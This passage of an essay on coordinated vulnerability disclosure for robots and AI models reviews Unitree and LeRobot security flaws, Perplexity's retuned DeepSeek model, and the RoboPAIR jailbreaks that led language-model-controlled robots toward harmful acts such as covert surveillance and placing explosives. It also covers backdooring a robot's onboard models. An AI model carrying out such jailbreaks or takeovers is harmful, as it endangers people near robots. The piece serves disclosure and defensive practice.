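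However, Perplexity was correcting the model's answers on political subjects, not a security vulnerability. Its correction also reached only people who chose R1 1776, while DeepSeek's original weights stayed the same. Outsiders who fix a model therefore face the same distribution problem as its developer, usually with a smaller audience. Tse and colleagues accept that openness can help people find and repair flaws sooner, but only if the community has the skills and coordination to act on its findings.

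A developer can provide some of that coordination. When an outsider offers corrected weights, the developer can test them, publish them as an official version and notify the deployers on its list. The correction then reaches more people than it would as another derivative model on a hosting site.

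## How disclosures to robot makers have gone

Four documented cases show how robot makers respond to reports. Three involve Unitree, a Chinese company that sells four-legged and humanoid robots, and the fourth involves LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library. In every case the flaws were in ordinary software around the robot, not in a learned policy.

| Case | When the maker learned of it | Maker's response | Publication | State of the fix |
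|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Bluetooth flaw | First contact on 14 May 2025 | Replied for two months, then fell silent | 20 September 2025 | Still missing from recent updates on 7 October 2025 |
| Unitree firmware flaw (CVE-2026-1442) | No notice before publication | None | 26 February 2026 | None at publication |
| Two Unitree G1 flaws (CVE-2026-76639 and CVE-2026-76640) | Around May 2026 | Checked the reports and paid $5,000 | 27 August 2026 | Cloud service repaired by 6 August; no confirmed firmware fix at publication |
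| LeRobot flaw (CVE-2026-25874) | December 2025 | Acknowledged the risk in January 2026 | 23 April 2026 | Planned for version 0.6.0 |

### Two months of emails about a Bluetooth flaw

In April 2025 the security researcher Andreas Makris found that someone within Bluetooth range could take full control of several models of Unitree robot. Makris and Kevin Finisterre give their account of what followed in *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (2025). On 14 May Finisterre contacted Unitree through LinkedIn and GitHub, and emailed more than a dozen addresses, including sales, marketing and recruitment. Unitree created an address for security reports two weeks later and advertised a security job soon afterwards.

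The researchers and Unitree never agreed on how to proceed. The researchers asked to demonstrate the attack in person or borrow a robot, and Unitree refused both requests. They also pressed the company about the licence for some of its code, a separate dispute that probably made agreement harder. On 20 July Unitree said repairs would "require full system iteration taking quarters or years". It stopped replying later that month. The researchers published on 20 September after waiting 129 days, nearly three times CERT/CC's standard 45 days.

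Their account is not entirely consistent. In the summary, they say Unitree gave no acknowledgement or timeline for a repair, but their dated entries record several replies and the estimate of quarters or years. The entries describe negotiations over a demonstration but don't record whether or when Unitree received the full technical details. If it never did, some of the delay came from the failed negotiations rather than slow engineering. But Unitree could have asked for a written report at any point, and Makris publicly posted the robots' shared encryption keys in July.

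The publicity had some effect. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) quotes a statement of 29 September, ten weeks after the estimate of quarters or years, in which Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Unitree did not name the flaws it had fixed, so it may have started with the easier ones. As of 7 October, recent updates still did not repair the Bluetooth flaw, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) by AHA!, a hacker group that can issue CVEs.

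The researchers published working attack code along with their description. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to keep their robots on isolated Wi-Fi networks and turn off Bluetooth. Owners needed that advice and a list of affected models, but not the code. A skilled attacker might have worked out the rest from the keys Makris had already posted, but the code also helped people who couldn't.

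### Publishing without telling the maker

Makris had dealt with Unitree before, over a backdoor he found in the Go1, an older robot dog. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) quotes Unitree as saying that hackers had "illegally obtained the management key" of an outside cloud service. Unitree added that its newer models were more secure and did not have this vulnerability. After the Bluetooth case, Makris announced he would publish any further findings without warning the company.

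He did so with CVE-2026-1442, a flaw in how Unitree protects its firmware updates. Someone who exploits it can produce altered firmware that a robot accepts as genuine. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) says that nobody tried to notify Unitree, "given past hostility to vulnerability disclosure communications". The advisory gives both 26 and 28 February as the disclosure date. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because the copy of the record from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), has a publication date of 27 February.

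Past hostility is a good reason to refuse a long embargo but a poor reason to give no notice. Makris first approached AHA! on 30 December, so they had 58 days to email Unitree's security address without delaying publication. Unitree might have ignored the email, and Chinese rules might have required it to pass the report to the government within two days. But the finders were going to publish anyway, so secrecy was no reason to leave out the one company that could repair the robots.

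The lack of notice probably did less harm than it would have with the Bluetooth flaw, since AHA! knew of no public method for putting altered firmware on a robot without the owner's knowledge. The tool Makris released also lets owners examine their robots' firmware, which is useful when a maker shares little information. As a fix, AHA! advised Unitree to have its robots check a digital signature on each update.

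### A faster repair in the cloud

Other researchers kept reporting flaws in Unitree's products. MITRE's *Unitree Go2 Mobile Program Tampering Enables Root RCE* (2026) records one that Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng found in the Go2 robot dog. It was published the same day as Makris's firmware flaw. Laflamme then spent about three months examining the G1, a humanoid that costs about $20,000.

He published the results on his own site as *UniBLEed*. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) gives the full title as "Unauthenticated Root RCE on Any Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Within Bluetooth Range". He describes two ways to take full control of a G1, one starting from the network and the other over Bluetooth. The Bluetooth attack relied partly on Unitree's cloud service, which released a robot's key without checking who owned the robot.

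According to Laflamme's timeline, quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), Unitree added an ownership check to the cloud service between 1 July and 6 August, about two months after the report. On 6 August, Unitree paid him $4,000 for the Bluetooth finding and $1,000 for the other finding. Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal.

The two-month figure covers only the cloud service. When Laflamme published on 27 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that any firmware release fixed either flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected by the Bluetooth flaw. An owner could therefore learn that a robot was vulnerable but not which firmware version to install.

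The cloud repair still helped, because it stopped attackers from using the service to get the key to a stranger's robot. Owners did not have to do anything, since Unitree could make the change in one place, much as OpenAI could withdraw a bad update to GPT-4o. The remaining flaws are in software on the robots, so a repair has to reach each machine.

### What three cases from one company can show

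Unitree may have become better at handling reports. In 2025 it created a security contact address, looked for security staff and promised a public reporting portal. Its planned public share sale and a US congressional committee's investigation of the Go1 backdoor also gave it reasons to take security more seriously by 2026.

However, the cases also differ in ways unrelated to Unitree's attitude. Part of Laflamme's finding had a quick server-side fix, while Unitree had told the 2025 researchers that theirs needed changes to the whole system. Laflamme also had no history of unanswered reports, unlike Makris and Finisterre. There are too few cases to tell how much of the improvement came from the company, the flaw or the researcher.

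The accounts come mainly from the finders, and Makris was involved in both cases that went badly. Unitree also attracts unusual attention because its robots are cheap and easy to buy, as Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum. A maker of expensive industrial arms may receive fewer reports and settle them privately. The three cases therefore can't show how often robot makers ignore reports, or whether Unitree is worse than its competitors.

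These cases do show that having somewhere to send a report matters. Finisterre had to write to more than a dozen email addresses in 2025, and two weeks passed before Unitree set up an address for security reports. Some competitors now publish clear instructions. The *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of AgiBot, another Chinese robot maker, lets finders report by email, web form or telephone. In *Vulnerability Reporting*, Boston Dynamics promises to investigate legitimate reports promptly, but finders must agree not to disrupt or harm robots they don't own. These promises about future reports are weaker evidence than a record of finished cases.

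### LeRobot and the research-tool defence

LeRobot can run a policy on one computer and send its commands to a robot over a network. A flaw in this software lets an attacker who can reach the computer run their own code on it without logging in. The flaw can also affect the program on the robot's side. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a researcher using the name chenpinji told the LeRobot team about the flaw in December 2025. In January, the team acknowledged the risk and said it would have to rewrite almost all of that part of the code.

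Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck later found the same flaw independently. NVD (2026), the US vulnerability database, received the CVE record on 23 April, between 113 and 143 days after the first report. A fix was still only planned for version 0.6.0. The Hacker News does not make clear whether chenpinji's report was private. If it was public, attackers could have read it months before most users heard of the problem. Keeping the flaw secret would not have protected users for long, though, because a second person found it within months.

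OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), a record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists LeRobot versions up to 0.5.1 as affected and no version as fixed. The record was last modified on 16 July, but its list already ended at 0.5.1 when it first appeared in April, so it does not show whether 0.6.0 contains the repair. Database entries often lag behind the software, so a deployer should look for the repair in LeRobot's release notes or code before relying on a newer version.

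Steven Palma, LeRobot's technical lead, said the project had "so far been primarily a research and prototyping tool", so the security of deployed systems had not been a strong focus. He promised more attention to it as companies began using LeRobot in production, and invited the community to help with fixes. His explanation of how the flaw arose is reasonable, since researchers often build experimental software for a private network, and rewriting it takes time.

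Calling the software experimental doesn't justify leaving users without a clear warning during the rewrite. The team could have told them in January to keep the software off any network that strangers can reach, which would have taken far less work than a patch. Research laboratories also have people standing near robots, and their computers may hold passwords and unpublished data. Hugging Face's *Unitree G1*, a page of LeRobot's documentation, now explains how to control the same humanoid that Laflamme examined and how to train policies for it. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

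Hugging Face also knew the risks of the Pickle format, which the flaw involves. It had already created a safer format for model data because of them. Lobstein pointed out that LeRobot's code included comments that made an automated security checker skip the risky lines. Someone had therefore dismissed or expected the checker's warnings before either researcher reported the flaw.

### Flaws in what the robot has learned

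Each of these four cases involved flaws in software with a known maintainer, and each received at least one CVE. Repairing the flaws did not require retraining a policy. A report is harder to write when the finder can make a policy output a dangerous movement, because the robot's software may be working as its programmers intended.

RoboPAIR, an early example from 2024, used carefully written instructions to jailbreak robots controlled by language models, including the Unitree Go2, and make them carry out harmful actions. The scenarios included covert surveillance and guiding a robot to place explosives, according to TechRadar. The researchers reported high success rates when they supplied the robot's API, the set of commands that its software accepts. That result applies to an attacker who knows those commands and can give the robot instructions, and less to a passer-by.

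In response to a finding like this, the language model's developer could train the model to refuse more reliably, the robot's maker could block dangerous commands before the robot carries them out, and a deployer could restrict who is allowed to give instructions. The maker should hear first, because a limit on the robot's movements still works when someone finds a new jailbreak. The model's developer should get the report too, since the same model may control other robots.

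An ordinary software flaw can let an attacker change a robot's AI model. Paganini reports that Laflamme lists replacing or backdooring the G1's onboard AI models among the things an attacker could do. A finder who sees a robot behave strangely should therefore check its files before blaming the policy's training. Such tampering is a greater concern than the use of jailbreaks alongside software flaws. TechRadar warns that combining a jailbreak with a flaw like the one in Unitree's Bluetooth software expands the opportunities for attack, but someone who already has full control of the robot's computer has little need to jailbreak its language model.

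Vision-language-action models (VLAs) raise a different problem, because they often have no refusal behavior to strengthen. The original developers of the best-known models are easy to identify. A group of universities and companies released OpenVLA, Physical Intelligence released π0, and NVIDIA released GR00T. Finding out which commercial robots use a version of these models is much harder.

Reporting another attack on OpenVLA to its developer can still be useful, even though similar attacks have been public since 2024 and no simple patch exists. The developer can add a warning to the model's documentation and use the attack to test its next version. It may also know of companies that use the model, which the researcher has no way to look up. None of this requires a long embargo, so reporting takes the researcher little more effort than sending an email.

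A robot maker's security policy may not cover the finding. AgiBot's policy excludes reports that are already public or have no demonstrable security impact. The first exclusion could rule out an attack that uses a published method, even if nobody knew that a particular robot was vulnerable to it. The second could rule out a dangerous movement that no attacker caused. The finder should then also send the report to the maker's product-safety staff.

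Papers on VLA attacks should state which developers and robot makers the researchers told, when they told them, and how each one replied. A deployer can't learn from a general assurance of responsible disclosure whether anyone is working on the problem. The Unitree and LeRobot timelines are useful because they contain this information, including details that make one side or the other look bad.

### What is different when the product can move

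A standard severity score can miss much of the danger from a robot. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, mainly by their effect on a computer's data and operation. AHA! estimated 7.3 for its part of the Bluetooth case, in which an attacker could walk a robot towards people. The LeRobot flaw scored 9.3. The two scores use different versions of CVSS, so they aren't directly comparable. But the Bluetooth score is lower partly because an attacker has to be nearby, which wouldn't stop someone who wants to hurt people around the robot.

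The LeRobot score has a similar gap. Its breakdown in OSV records no effect beyond the vulnerable system, although The Hacker News lists harm to connected robots and risks to physical safety among the possible results. A report about a robot should describe how the robot could move and who could be in its way, as well as give a score.

Repairs reach robots more slowly when owners have to install them, because a robot may be in storage, in the middle of a job or offline for security reasons. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that malicious software could also secretly stop a Unitree robot from accepting new firmware. The maker therefore needs to give owners a way to check that an update has worked and to restore a compromised robot.

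Fleets add to the danger because their robots share the same weaknesses. The Unitree models in the Bluetooth case all used the same keys, so anyone with the keys for one robot had them for all. The 2025 researchers warned that one infected robot could infect others nearby. Laflamme made a similar claim about the G1, but he tested it with only two robots in one room. His test makes spread through a warehouse plausible but doesn't show how far or how fast it would go.

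A shared policy can cause trouble even without an attacker. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous movement once in 100,000 tasks. On average, a laboratory that runs 50 tasks a day would see it about once every five and a half years, while a company with 400 robots that each perform 500 tasks a day would see it twice a day. A finder who sees a rare failure on one robot should ask the maker how many others run the same policy, because the answer affects how urgent the warning is.

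Some buyers need a private warning before everyone else. Nottinghamshire Police in the UK were testing a Unitree Go2 while Makris and Finisterre were preparing to publish. The two say the trial covered armed sieges and hostage negotiations, where an attacker might be within Bluetooth range and have an obvious reason to interfere. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he and Finisterre tried to contact the force to warn it about the flaw before publication, but it ignored them.

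Police forces receive many strange messages, so a warning about hacking a robot dog may not reach the person who operates it. A national cyber security agency can confirm who the finder is and pass on the warning with more authority. The finder should contact the agency well before publication, particularly if the maker has stopped replying and can't be relied on to warn its customers. The warning only needs to name the affected models and advise the police to turn off Bluetooth or keep the robot out of armed operations until the flaw is fixed.
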